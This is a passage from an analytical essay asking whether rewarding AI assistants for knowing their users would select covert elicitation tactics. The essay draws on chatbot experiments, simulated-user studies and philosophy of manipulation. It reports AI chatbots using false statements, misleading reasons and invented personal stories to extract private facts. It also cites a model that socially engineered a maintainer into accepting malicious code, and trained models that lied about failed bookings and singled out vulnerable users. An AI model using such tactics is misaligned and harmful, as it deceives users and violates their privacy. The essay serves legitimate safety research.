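In November 2024, the study recruited 84 Chinese adults, mostly students with technical backgrounds, through posters in WeChat groups. Each person had nine conversations, three each about studying, work and everyday life. As in the London experiment, participants learned the true purpose only at the end.

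The chatbots used seven approaches. The baseline chatbot tried to elicit personal information discreetly, but without any special tactic. Four others each kept to one tactic:

- drifting from a harmless subject toward a sensitive one
- making a false statement about the user for them to correct
- mentioning what other people do or say
- giving a misleading reason for needing the information

Another chatbot switched among these tactics at random, and an adaptive one chose among them based on how the user was responding. The fitness assistant's "cost isn't an issue for you" is an example of the false-statement tactic.

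The researchers told half of the chatbot versions to obtain a specific kind of information, such as financial or medical facts, and the other half to increase disclosure in general. Seven approaches, each with and without a target, make 14 versions, so if the researchers divided people evenly, only about six people used each one.

When the chatbot had a target, the six approaches with tactics together obtained at least one fact of the right kind in 61.7% of conversations, compared with 20.2% for the discreet baseline. The paper's abstract gives this difference as a 205% increase. The adaptive chatbot succeeded most often, in 73.3% of conversations, followed by the chatbot that gave misleading reasons, at 63.3%. The one that made false statements succeeded least often of the six, at 46.2%.

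These numbers have problems. Zhang and colleagues compare the adaptive chatbot with a baseline of 32.7% instead of 20.2%, without explaining why. Relative to 32.7%, adapting the tactics raised the success rate by 124%. The chatbot that mentioned other people reportedly obtained a targeted fact in 53.5% of conversations but averaged only 0.31 targeted facts. If both figures are per conversation, this is impossible, since every success requires at least one fact. The tactics probably helped, but it is hard to say how much.

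The tactics helped less when the chatbots had no target. Chatbots with tactics obtained some personal information in 85.9% of conversations, compared with 53.5% for the baseline. The average number of facts rose by about 31%, from 1.73 to 2.26.

Giving chatbots a target strongly affected which facts they obtained. Those told to seek authenticating information, which proves who someone is, got some in about 44% of conversations, while those without a target never did. People revealed facts about their lifestyle in at least 76% of conversations, regardless of the chatbot's target. A chatbot with no target therefore mostly learns what people readily share, but a target can lead it to facts they would not otherwise mention.

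The task also affected how many targeted facts the chatbots collected. Conversations about studying yielded an average of 0.89, those about work 0.76 and those about everyday life 0.54. Zhang and colleagues suggest that study and work offer more natural openings for questions about topics like money and achievements.

### Did people like the chatbots more?

The paper's abstract says that people failed to detect the manipulation and rated the manipulative chatbot as more empathetic and trustworthy. The detailed results support only part of this. When the adaptive chatbot had no target, people rated it significantly higher than the baseline for trust, usability and satisfaction, and found it less effort to use. When it had a target, its ratings on those three measures were not significantly lower than the baseline's, but the paper reports no significant gain.

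None of the rating scales measured empathy, so the evidence on it comes from participants' comments. People described some chatbots as polite, patient or warm, and one participant found it hard to refuse such an enthusiastic chatbot. But the researchers list this kind of comment mainly for the chatbots that made false statements, mentioned other people, gave misleading reasons or switched at random. Some people found the adaptive chatbot impersonal. Its success therefore probably did not depend on seeming especially kind.

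Many people thought the questions were meant to help. One participant believed the chatbot was asking for more information so it could solve the task better. This assumption was reasonable, and it means a chatbot may not have to hide its purpose very carefully, because users will think of an innocent explanation themselves.

It is less clear that people failed to notice the tactics. The scales measured usability, trust, effort and negative attitudes, so they can show that people were content but not whether anyone suspected anything. A person can notice that a chatbot is trying to get information out of them and still find it useful. People also complained that several of the chatbots that kept to one tactic, and the one that switched at random, wandered off topic, which suggests that they noticed something odd even if they did not see a motive.

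### How much weight 84 people can bear

The study has hundreds of conversations, but each person contributed nine, and someone who talks freely in one conversation will probably do so in the next. The main statistical test appears to count conversations from the same person as separate evidence, which would make the result look more certain than it is. Disclosure also varied widely between people, with the least open person revealing only 13% as much as the most open. With about six people per version, one unusually open participant could noticeably raise a chatbot's average.

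Zhang and colleagues also tried three models and found no significant differences between them, which they take as evidence that even small models could do this. But GPT-4o wrote all the replies that participants saw. The smaller models only handled steps that participants didn't see, such as judging the user's state and choosing a tactic, so the result does not show that a small model could handle the whole conversation as well.

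The researchers did not check whether the facts were true, partly to protect people's anonymity. Participants said afterwards that they had given real information. But in the London experiment, many people lied to chatbots that asked too bluntly, so a chatbot could score higher on a count of unchecked facts without learning more.

The team argues that its results may understate the danger, because students tend to know more about technology and privacy than other people do. But the results may also overstate it, because students may have trusted a chatbot on a university's own server more than an unfamiliar one elsewhere, and they had agreed to take part in a study. The experiment is a good reason to test adaptive tactics on a larger scale.

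### When people have a reason to hide something

Participants in both experiments had no reason to be secretive beyond ordinary caution. Researchers can use a game to give people such a reason. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) covers two years of studies with more than 80,000 participants. The institute's work includes a guessing game in which one player hides a personal fact and may lie to protect it. The game involved 5,060 conversations and 35 models.

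Such a game scores whether a guess about a hidden fact is correct, whereas the chatbot experiments counted facts, so a lie earned as much credit as the truth. To do well in the game, a model has to judge which answers to believe. That makes the game closer to a user-knowledge reward, which also depends on whether the final estimate is correct. But a model could guess well through inference without being skilled at getting people to talk.

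In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the institute's research, Gausen (2025) describes experiments in which people talked with AI systems. About 16,000 people played social deduction games and had an incentive not to share information if their partner was an AI. Gausen concludes that the systems were "superhuman" at extracting secrets.

If so, knowing to be careful gives limited protection, much as it did for Scharff's prisoners. But the talk gives no success rates for these games, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The incentive also complicates the comparison, because it gave people a reason to hold back from an AI. A system that seemed human could therefore have learned more without being better at asking questions. An assistant that is openly an AI would not have that advantage.

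### What the instructions leave open

In the London and Beijing experiments, the researchers told the models which tactics to use. Neither group trained a model with a reward for learning about people. The results show what a chatbot can get people to reveal when instructed to, but not whether a model would discover the same tactics by itself. The London results also leave it unclear which tactic a reward would favor, because the blunter chatbots collected more facts but people probably lied less to the reciprocal one.

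Both experiments also lack a chatbot told to ask relevant questions and give the true reason for asking, which would be the most useful comparison for an honest developer. The participant who expected questions about their skills would probably have answered them willingly. If honest explanations work about as well as sympathy or a misleading reason, an assistant has little to gain from being covert.

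Neither group measured whether the facts improved the chatbot's advice, and many of the facts could not have. The chatbots sought personal data for its own sake, so they were in a similar position to an assistant rewarded for learning a user's whole profile.

There is some evidence that models can turn to social tactics without being told to. The AI Security Institute reports that in the summer of 2026, a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge took unauthorized actions, including using social engineering to try to get the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The model had only a goal that a person could help it reach, and it came up with the social tactics itself. This is a single case, though, and the model was trying to influence a person's decision rather than learn about them.

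## Would training select these tactics?

The argument that training would select covert tactics starts with the reward, which rises as the assistant's model of the user becomes more accurate. Some tactics get people to answer more often or more truthfully than others, and reinforcement learning makes whatever increases the reward more common. The reward has no penalty for hiding a purpose or inventing an experience, so if a covert tactic brings in better information than an open one, training should make the assistant more covert.

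The reward's definition determines what it counts. The argument depends on two questions of fact: how people respond to each tactic, and whether training would discover the better one.

### A model with one fact

Suppose the fitness assistant wants to know whether money is tight for a user, and the classifier starts at 50% for yes and 50% for no. Let a be the probability that a tactic gets an answer, and h the probability that the answer is true. The classifier takes answers at face value. A true answer therefore raises its probability for the truth from 0.5 to 1, a lie lowers it to 0, and silence leaves it alone. The expected gain in accuracy is

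a[0.5h − 0.5(1 − h)] = 0.5a(2h − 1)

If only half the answers are true, the tactic earns nothing, however many people answer.

The rates in this table are invented, though they loosely follow the London experiment, in which people told the blunt chatbots more but probably also lied to them more.

| Tactic | Answer rate a | Truth rate h | Expected gain | Gain if the classifier allows for lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
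| Bare question | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Invented story | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.315 | 0.28 |
| Question with a good reason | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Question that admits the fact is irrelevant | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.135 | 0.12 |

When income affects the recommendation, the assistant does best by asking about it and explaining why. The story works less well, but better than asking without an explanation, so a reward for accuracy can favor openness.

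Income makes no difference for the user with the bad knee. An assistant that explained itself honestly would have to admit this, and the answer rate would fall to 0.3. The story doesn't bring up relevance, so if its rates hold up, it still earns 0.315, more than twice as much as the honest explanation. Covert tactics therefore have the largest advantage when the user has no reason to answer.

Lying about why a question is relevant could yield an even larger gain than the story. If users believe that their income determines which exercises are safe, the rates return to 0.85 and 0.95 and the gain to 0.38. In Zhang and colleagues' Beijing experiment, the chatbot that gave misleading reasons obtained the target facts more often than any other single-tactic chatbot. Training might therefore produce false explanations before false personal stories.

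These results are sensitive to the numbers used. The bare question earns as much as the story once 85% of its answers are true. The number of turns also matters. If a story takes two turns and a question takes one, the story earns 0.16 per turn and the question 0.18, so an assistant with 20 attributes to fill in and ten turns might just ask bare questions.

In the last column, the classifier accounts for how often each tactic gets a truthful answer, instead of treating every answer as true. It gives the stated value a probability of h, the tactic's rate of truthful answers. The average probability it gives to the truth is then h² + (1 − h)², and the expected gain becomes 0.5a(2h − 1)². The story's expected gain is now almost four times that of the bare question, up from less than twice. A better classifier therefore increases the value of candid answers and of any tactic that produces them.

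### What else the developer rewards

A developer could reward the assistant for the number of answers it gets, which is easier to measure than their accuracy. The bare question would then score 0.9, the explained question 0.85 and the story 0.7. This reward would teach the assistant to ask too many personal questions but would give it little reason to seek information covertly.

Developers usually also want users to like the assistant. If the reward counts answers and adds a term for user approval, the story scores higher than the bare question once it earns 0.2 more from approval. Such a difference is plausible, because the reciprocal chatbot that Zhan and colleagues tested worried people less than the blunter ones did.

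Approval ratings are a poor safeguard because people can only mark an assistant down for a tactic they notice. Ratings would also favor questions asked for a good reason, but they do the most damage when the assistant has no good reason to ask.

### Simulated users who answer everything

In the fitness task, the pressure toward covert tactics almost disappears. Wan and colleagues told each simulated user to stick to its backstory and keep its answers short, and gave it no reason to hold anything back. If users always answer and always tell the truth, the bare question earns 0.5, the most any tactic can earn in the model above.

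Asking plain questions left little room for an invented story to do better. A scripted agent that asks up to five such questions, such as whether the user prefers indoor or outdoor activities, and then makes a recommendation was right for 88% of simulated users. The best trained assistant reached 87.5%.

The published dialogues from the teaching task are consistent with this. The teacher trained for accuracy opens by asking how the student learns best. The teacher trained for log-accuracy offers a hands-on activity, and when the student hesitates, it asks how they usually like to learn. After about 10,000 training steps, the teacher with the differenced accuracy bonus asked about the student's preference in its first turn. The researchers had multiplied the bonus by nine to balance it against the ordinary reward, so the teachers had an incentive to learn the student's preference, and they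 did so by asking.

The researchers picked these few dialogues as illustrations, but there is no reason to expect more devious tactics from a teacher whose students answer every question. The results show that a user-knowledge reward doesn't produce covert tactics when users have nothing to hide, but they provide little evidence about what happens when users do.

### How well simulated users copy human reticence

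Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers of an airline or an online shop in 165 tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users. The simulated users volunteered more information at the start. A person might say only that they need help with a return, while a simulated user would give a full name, an email address and an order number. The simulated users were also more polite and complained less when something went wrong. The AI agent serving them succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users.

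Similarly, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports politeness markers such as "please" in 39.2% of simulated users' messages and 19.9% of people's.

But the people in Zhou's study were acting too. They had an assigned goal and an invented order number, and no secrets of their own to protect. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used conversations in which more was at stake. In these 2,790 conversations, an AI sales agent talked with parents who were considering a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children, and 793 ended in a payment. Chen gave a language model the real conversation up to a certain point, asked it to write the parent's next message, and compared that with what the parent actually wrote.

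Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, such as "busy" or "no need", compared with 13.5% of the simulated messages. The simulated parents tended to ask about the price instead.

The figures for neutral questions are the most relevant here, because those questions are the closest in Chen's data to the bare question. Real parents resisted after 9 of 85 such questions and simulated parents after 2. This gap points the same way as the rest of the evidence, but with so few cases it could be chance, and resisting a salesperson is not the same as withholding a fact. Real parents resisted after 4 of 19 attempts at rapport, which gives no sign that friendliness reduced their resistance.

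Prompting simulated users to behave more realistically has had mixed results. Chen told the simulated user that it may lose interest. This made the average level of resistance realistic, but it also made eventual buyers too reluctant. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their own findings. It brought some habits closer to people's, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

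People's privacy choices seem especially hard to simulate. *PrivacySIM* tested how well nine language models could predict 1,000 people's answers to questions about sharing data. Even with information about each person's attitudes and experience, the best model matched 40.4% of the answers. Larger models and longer reasoning barely helped. Without that information, the models predicted the answers of an average person and did worst with the people most concerned about privacy, matching about 34% of their answers. An assistant would gain most from a covert tactic with these people, and simulated users are likely to misrepresent them, although people may behave differently in conversation than on a questionnaire.

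Some developers are already building tougher simulated users. In *UserLM-R1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that existing ones give in too easily when an agent pressures them, and train a model to spot and resist tricks such as false urgency. On a test of 220 such tricks, GPT-4o rated this model's strategy 74.5 out of 100, compared with 59.1 for the best model from another company. The researchers did not check whether their model withholds as much information as a person would.

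Simulated users therefore differ from real ones in two ways, which have opposite effects on training. They answer plain questions too readily, so a covert tactic gains nothing over asking directly. They also yield too readily to pressure, which could make a manipulative tactic look better in training than it would be with people. After a sales pitch, for instance, 75.2% of Chen's simulated parents seemed to be considering the offer, compared with 45.3% of the real ones. Correcting only the first error would produce users who refuse plain questions but are still too easily persuaded by stories, and training with them would favor covert elicitation more strongly than training with real users would.

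### Whether earlier training would hold

An assistant that has learned not to lie may never tell the invented story, and training cannot reinforce a story that is never told. How rare does the story have to be for training not to reinforce it?

With the rates in the table, the story's advantage over the bare question is 0.315 − 0.18 = 0.135. Individual results vary a lot, so it takes about 60 attempts at each tactic to distinguish a difference of that size from chance. A model that tells such a story in one conversation out of 100 would reach 60 attempts in about 6,000 practice conversations, which is a modest amount of training. A model that tells one in only one conversation out of a million would probably never do so during training.

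Many training procedures also penalize a model for drifting from its original behavior. With the usual penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If β is 0.02, the odds of a story against a bare question rise by a factor of about 850, so a model that originally chose the story 1% of the time would end up choosing it 90% of the time. With a stronger penalty, a β of 0.05, it would choose the story 13% of the time. A model that started at one in a million would stay below one in a thousand in either case. Earlier safety training can therefore keep the tactic rare if it makes the story unlikely enough to begin with, but a mild reluctance to deceive isn't enough.

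In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, further training that rewarded misconduct. Before this training, the model behaved well in nearly all of the scenarios. Other language models played the users and gave the model's replies a thumbs up or down. Some users wanted support for a harmful habit, and others wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed.

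Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use and telling users that failed bookings had gone through. Users approved of both. They could not see the booking tool, so they did not know the bookings had failed. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed the same behaviors.

In another version, only 2% of the users rewarded the model for encouraging a harmful habit. The model learned to recognize these users from their background and encouraged the habit in them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The researchers had described these users as gullible or dependent, but the result did not rely on that description.

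An assistant with a user-knowledge reward might learn something similar. It could ask candid users plain questions and use the stories only with people who seemed guarded. Its average behavior would look fine, but it would be using covert tactics on the people who most wanted to keep something private. Because it was trained to learn about its users, it would also be well equipped to tell the two groups apart.

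Williams and colleagues had trouble preventing any of this. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up 75% of it. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model switched from lying about bookings to talking users out of their trips. A developer who screened out invented stories might likewise end up with an assistant that used false assumptions instead.

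The experiment nonetheless differs from rewarding an assistant for knowing its users. The researchers rewarded approval, and they used simulated users designed to reward misconduct rather than real people. The models were also small and are now old. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and produced no more harm than training on one or two. Sharing a confidence that brings a reward several turns later might be just as hard to learn, although a bonus after every turn, as in CURIO, is meant to overcome that kind of difficulty.

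Later work extends this concern beyond simulated ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) cites a disclosure by OpenAI that year as a sign that learning from user feedback can make a model sycophantic (prone to flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). Its experiments show that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can spread false information through a model's replies. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies misalignment in language models that compete for an audience. Both papers, however, concern rewards for pleasing people rather than for knowing them.

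### Changing the user instead of learning about them

In one of the published teaching dialogues, the entropy-trained teacher does share a preference of its own. The student likes stories, but the teacher says, "I actually prefer hands-on learning too", as though the student had just expressed that preference, and then pushes a hands-on lesson. The student goes along with it and says they learn best by doing things.

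The teacher has claimed a taste it does not have, and the student has changed their self-description to match. The teacher elicited nothing here, because the student had already stated a preference. But the classifier receives both the old statement and the new one, and the entropy bonus does not depend on which is true. This dialogue shows that an assistant can improve its score by changing how a user describes themselves, but a single dialogue can't show that training made such claims more common.

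Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze the general form of this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Standard training methods assume that what a person wants stays fixed. In one of their examples, a recommendation system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He hates the first one, which scores −100, but it makes him a believer, and each later one scores 100. Over three or more steps, the system gets the highest total score by converting him.

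An assistant usually can't change a user's injury or income to match its guess, but preferences are easier to change. A company that trains on real people, without written profiles, might check the assistant's model of each user against what that user later chooses. The assistant could then predict those choices very well by talking everyone into yoga.

An assistant could also make users more willing to talk. Suppose guarded users answer half of its questions, and 95% of those answers are truthful, so that each question earns an average reward of 0.225. If one turn of friendly small talk raises the answer rate to 0.7, each later question earns 0.315. Opening with small talk then lowers the total reward in a three-turn conversation (0.63, against 0.675 for asking a question every turn) but raises it in a four-turn conversation (0.945 against 0.90), and the advantage grows with each additional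 turn.

Carroll and colleagues describe this pattern, in which influence becomes worthwhile once there is enough time to benefit from it. Training on short conversations would remove that incentive, but it can also hide the harms of influence. Their example is clickbait, which attracts attention at first but loses trust over time. Likewise, an assistant trained on single conversations would lose no reward if a user worked out a month later that its story about the gym membership was false.

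The paper also compares eight ways of deciding which of a person's views should count when the person changes, such as the view at the start or the one at the end. Each either leaves the system an incentive for unwanted influence or makes it so cautious that it can do very little. The work consists of theory and toy examples, so it shows which incentives a reward creates but not whether a language model would act on them.

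### Assistants that already presume

Training may not need to discover some covert moves, because assistants may already make them. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, studied four assistants that nobody had trained or told to draw people out. Each talked to 300 simulated users over 80 sessions. Each user had 24 attributes taken from real US census records. The assistants could consult their memory of earlier sessions in one condition but not in the other.

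When assistants had memory, 38% of their replies used something about the user from an earlier session, often by assuming it was true. For example, a user who had once mentioned changing shifts might later get advice that assumed shift work, then confirm it and add a detail. After the opening message, users revealed the exact value of an attribute in 18.5% of their messages to assistants with memory, compared with 12.1% of their messages to assistants without it. Assistants without memory asked more open questions but learned less.

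The effect compounded because each confirmed detail gave the assistant something more to presume. When the researchers edited out all mentions of certain attributes for ten sessions, users disclosed less about them, and the drop was about twice as large as the effect of each mention on the very next message would predict.

Refusing did not protect users much either. In a version where simulated users avoided stating their attributes, those without health insurance declined to discuss insurance more often than others did. After a refusal, the assistant became more likely to guess that the person was uninsured. In the model at the start of this section, silence is worth nothing, but it can be informative when people with something to hide are more likely to keep quiet.

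Few of these presumptions were wrong, and they resemble the claims that Scharff put to prisoners. An assistant does not deceive a user by repeating what the user once told it, and the replies were also more helpful and more consistent with earlier conversations. The habit would therefore already be in place when training began to reward user knowledge, and a reward for quality would not discourage it. The main results come from simulated users, who may confirm things more readily than people do. In a pilot with eight people, whom the researchers had asked not to state their attributes, the assistant still learned more about each person with its memory on.

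No published experiment appears to have tested the selection argument directly by training an assistant on guarded users, rewarding it for knowing them, and counting its covert tactics before and after. Such an experiment would need simulated users who refuse and lie about as often as people do, and the reward would have to cover facts that don't affect the help users receive. Researchers would first need to measure how often real people answer, and how often they tell the truth, in response to each tactic. The London experiment comes closest to providing these rates, but it checked the truthfulness of only a sample of participants.

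## When drawing someone out becomes manipulation

Even if training did teach an assistant to draw people out covertly, the assistant might not be manipulating them. People hide their purposes for many reasons, including kindness. Someone who suspects a friend is short of money may propose a cheap café and wait to see whether the friend mentions money.

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. In most of their examples, the manipulator wants someone to do something, such as buy a car or cancel a trip. The fitness assistant tries to get information from the user. The user has to decide whether to share it, and a tactic can interfere with that decision even if the resulting exercise plan is exactly right.

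### Influence the user cannot see

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, calls theirs an especially influential version of this view. They count an influence as hidden if people are not aware of it and could not easily become aware. The manipulator usually hides the influence by exploiting a weakness in how someone makes decisions.

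The invented story about the gym membership fits this description well. The weakness is people's habit of responding to a confidence by sharing one of their own, and the user does not know that the assistant is relying on it. A user who knew this could decide whether to confide in return.

It is less clear how much a person has to know. Nobody understands every cause of their own behavior, and a smile can put people at ease without their thinking about why. Defenders of the view can answer that it is enough for people's ordinary assumptions about why someone is talking to them to be roughly right. A user who hears "Are you comfortable with your finances?" will assume that the assistant is asking so it can suggest something affordable. If it is asking only to complete a profile, its purpose is hidden even though it asked the question openly.

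*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation by an AI system as covertly steering a user toward an objective the user doesn't know about. It cites experiments by Sabour and colleagues in which conversational agents with hidden objectives steered people toward harmful financial and emotional decisions, even when the agents had no instructions about which tactics to use.

The main objection is that some manipulation happens in the open. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows an example from Anne Barnhill in which Janice plans a trip to New York. Her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. She may know exactly what he is doing. In another example, from Moti Gorin, a candidate for promotion openly tempts a rival, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again.

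Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence view makes manipulation depend too much on the victim. If a car buyer sees through a salesperson's appeal to their pride, the view implies that the salesperson didn't manipulate them, even though the salesperson does the same thing whether or not the buyer notices. People would then be tempted to teach buyers to be more alert instead of restraining the salesperson.

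A defender could say that trying to hide an influence is enough for manipulation, even if the other person notices it. Klenk considers this reply and notes that Susser and his co-authors reject it. In their view, the salesperson only attempted to manipulate the buyer. The difference hardly matters for a developer, who has to decide whether to allow the invented story before knowing which users will see through it.

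### Leading someone astray

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares manipulating someone to adjusting their psychological levers of belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should pay attention to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Manipulation is an attempt to move someone away from these ideals.

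On one account, whether influence is manipulative depends on the ideals the influencer accepts. This makes manipulation similar to lying, since someone who says what they believe to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers this account the most significant recent attempt to clarify the concept.

By this standard, the invented story misleads in several ways. The user comes to believe the assistant had a hard winter, and may feel sympathy for a hardship that never happened. The story also turns the user's attention to money, which makes no difference to the advice for someone with a bad knee. Noggle counts this as manipulation too, because drawing attention to something irrelevant, even something true, can lead a person astray.

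The account allows more appeal to emotion than the hidden-influence view might suggest. In one of Noggle's examples, a speaker describes starving children in vivid detail so that a listener will feel as sad as the speaker thinks the children's suffering deserves. This is not manipulation, although the speaker is using more than argument. An assistant would be doing something similar if it spoke gently to a nervous user so that they could think clearly about their injury.

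One difficulty with Noggle's account is that it implies sincere people can never manipulate. Gillian Brock gave the example of an advertiser who uses emotional appeals and believes in them. Noggle accepts that this advertiser is not a manipulator, but says we can still criticize them on other grounds. On this account, an assistant that treated confiding as good for everyone could likewise press people about their finances without manipulating them.

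The account also doesn't easily explain why pressure can be manipulative. Suppose the assistant asks about income in every reply until the user gives in. It has told no lies and the user has no false beliefs, yet many people would call nagging manipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle later tried to cover such cases by arguing that pressure works when people act against their better judgment, which is also a kind of mistake. It is not yet clear whether other philosophers will accept this.

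### Not caring about the user's reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it shows that person the reasons for doing so. Janice's father may think she has good reason to stay at home, but his guilt trip is still manipulative because he would have used it whether or not it helped her see that reason.

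This is uncomfortably close to how a reward for knowing the user works. The assistant earns the same reward whether the user sees a good reason to answer or only feels obliged to, so the reward gives it no incentive to distinguish between the two.

Klenk's definition also seems to condemn some honest questions. Suppose training taught the assistant to explain its questions only because explanations bring in more answers. It would drop the explanations if they stopped working, or replace them with false ones if those worked better. By this definition, it could be manipulating the user while telling the truth. That sounds odd for a single question but less odd for the assistant's behavior as a whole, since the user with the bad knee gets an honest reason only because honest reasons happen to bring in more answers.

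Klenk wondered in 2021 whether machines could aim to reveal reasons at all, since most AI systems did not understand causes. Current language models have largely removed that doubt, because they can explain, for example, why jumping is bad for an injured knee. But a model's ability to give reasons doesn't show that it chooses a method because the method reveals them.

Carelessness is common, so the definition covers a great deal, including much of ordinary selling and parents who distract a small child instead of explaining. Klenk accepts this because he does not think manipulation is always wrong. This breadth does not refute the definition, but it makes it less useful to a developer, who would still have to work out which manipulation to prevent.

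### Definitions written for AI systems

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe four dimensions along which definitions of manipulation differ: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They do not settle on one definition.

An AI system has an *incentive* for a behavior if the behavior increases its reward during training. One way to look for incentives is to draw a causal diagram, with arrows leading from the system's actions to its reward. In CURIO, one path runs through what the user discloses, so the assistant has an incentive to influence what the user discloses. PersonalAgent's reward for inference has no such path, because the system reads finished conversations.

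A system has *intent* if it acts as though it were reasoning or planning how a behavior will serve some objective. *Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change their behavior, beliefs or preferences. Judging *harm* requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and that comparison is often disputable. A user who reveals a low income and gets a gym discount is better off, but one who gets the same yoga routine as before has lost some privacy, and it is hard to say how much that matters.

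Some researchers avoid the problem of harm by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues think this goes too far. A program that chooses math exercises, for example, is supposed to change what students believe.

The four dimensions help locate a disagreement but don't resolve it, because they include no threshold for how much of each makes a behavior manipulative. Carroll and colleagues argue that covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They think people who know about an influence are either persuaded, if they agree to it, or coerced, if they don't. Janice's guilt trip is a problem for this claim, since she doesn't welcome the pressure but still has a choice.

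*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's text as manipulative if it is likely to change someone's behavior, beliefs or preferences by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in a way that is likely to damage their decision-making. This definition doesn't require the model to intend anything.

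They also separate the harm done by the process of influence from the harm done by its outcome. Tricking someone into eating well harms their control over their own decisions, even if the diet is good for them. By the same reasoning, an invented story could wrong the user with the bad knee even if the assistant's knowledge of their income never led to anything bad.

El-Sayed and colleagues list the mechanisms through which a model can influence people. One is building trust and rapport, which includes flattery, mirroring, claims of shared interests and remarks that suggest a relationship. They think rapport carries some risk of harm in itself, because an AI system has no feelings or bonds and can create the illusion that it does. They see little such risk in personalization, although it can make other tactics more effective.

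A list like this can help a developer search for problems, but a mechanism on it can serve good or bad purposes. For this reason, Noggle argued against treating any method as manipulative in itself, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Trust, for example, makes people more receptive to both good arguments and tricks. Even a polite question about a bad knee relies on rapport, and an assistant shouldn't be rude to avoid that.

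### Can a trained assistant intend anything?

Noggle's and Klenk's criteria both describe the influencer's state of mind. They are fairly easy to apply to an interrogator like Hanns Scharff, who drew people out deliberately, but harder to apply to a language model that tells a story because similar stories scored well in training.

Some definitions of intent don't require consciousness. Carroll and colleagues describe one by Hal Ashton. Under this definition, a system intends a result if it had other options, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The fitness assistant could have asked a question instead, and it can read the user's reply. If rewards in training count as benefits, foresight is the condition that is hard to establish. The model might expect the story to make the user talk about money, or it might have picked up a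 habit of telling stories to hesitant people.

Behavior offers some clues. If the assistant tells the story only when it doesn't know the user's income, it is acting as though it tells the story to find out. If it tells everyone the story, habit is a better explanation. Zachary Kenton and colleagues use a similar idea to define agents, roughly as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects.

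People can also manipulate without planning to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who sends lavish presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and seem meant to, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Marcia Baron thinks manipulation requires only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. An assistant that pursues an accurate user model by whatever method works fits Baron's description more easily than Noggle's.

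Philosophers have proposed several ways to treat algorithms that influence people without intending to: drop the requirement of intent, deny that such algorithms manipulate, say that they manipulate only in a looser sense, or blame the designer for not taking enough care. The last option suits a user-knowledge reward because a person chose the reward. A developer is reckless if they know that the reward doesn't depend on how the assistant learns about users and still train the assistant on guarded users without any other check, even if the model intends nothing.

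A test for manipulation based only on training incentives would misclassify some behavior, although it would let researchers examine the reward and the simulated users instead of guessing at the model's intentions. The reward that favors an invented story also favors an honest question, so the test would count both as manipulation. It would also miss a model that had copied a confiding manner from novels or online forums without being rewarded for it, even though the user would hear the same false story.

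If the test also required covertness and harm, it would no longer count the honest question as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that it would still count a covert and harmful act that a model did once, by chance, while trying out different behaviors. In the earlier calculation, a model that told such stories in 1% of conversations before training could tell them in 90% afterward. The few stories before training look accidental, but the reward produced the later pattern.

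For a developer, that increase can largely substitute for the intent we look for when we judge people. It shows that the story became common because it brought in information. Whether the model understands this may affect how we should regard it, but makes little difference to the user or to what the developer should fix.

### Verdicts on the five moves

The table applies each criterion as if a person had made the move knowingly, which sets aside the problem of machine intent. In the first row, the assistant asks about the user's knee injury and says why it matters. In the other rows, it tries to learn the same user's income, which has no effect on the recommendation.

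| Move | Hidden influence | Leading astray | Carelessness | Four dimensions | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question with a true reason | No | No | Only if the reason is there just to get an answer | No; it is open and does little harm | No |
| Bare question | Yes, if the user wrongly assumes the answer will help | Yes, if the assistant wants the user to assume so | Yes | Weak case; only the purpose is covert | Probably not |
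| Invented story | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong case, though the harm varies | Yes |
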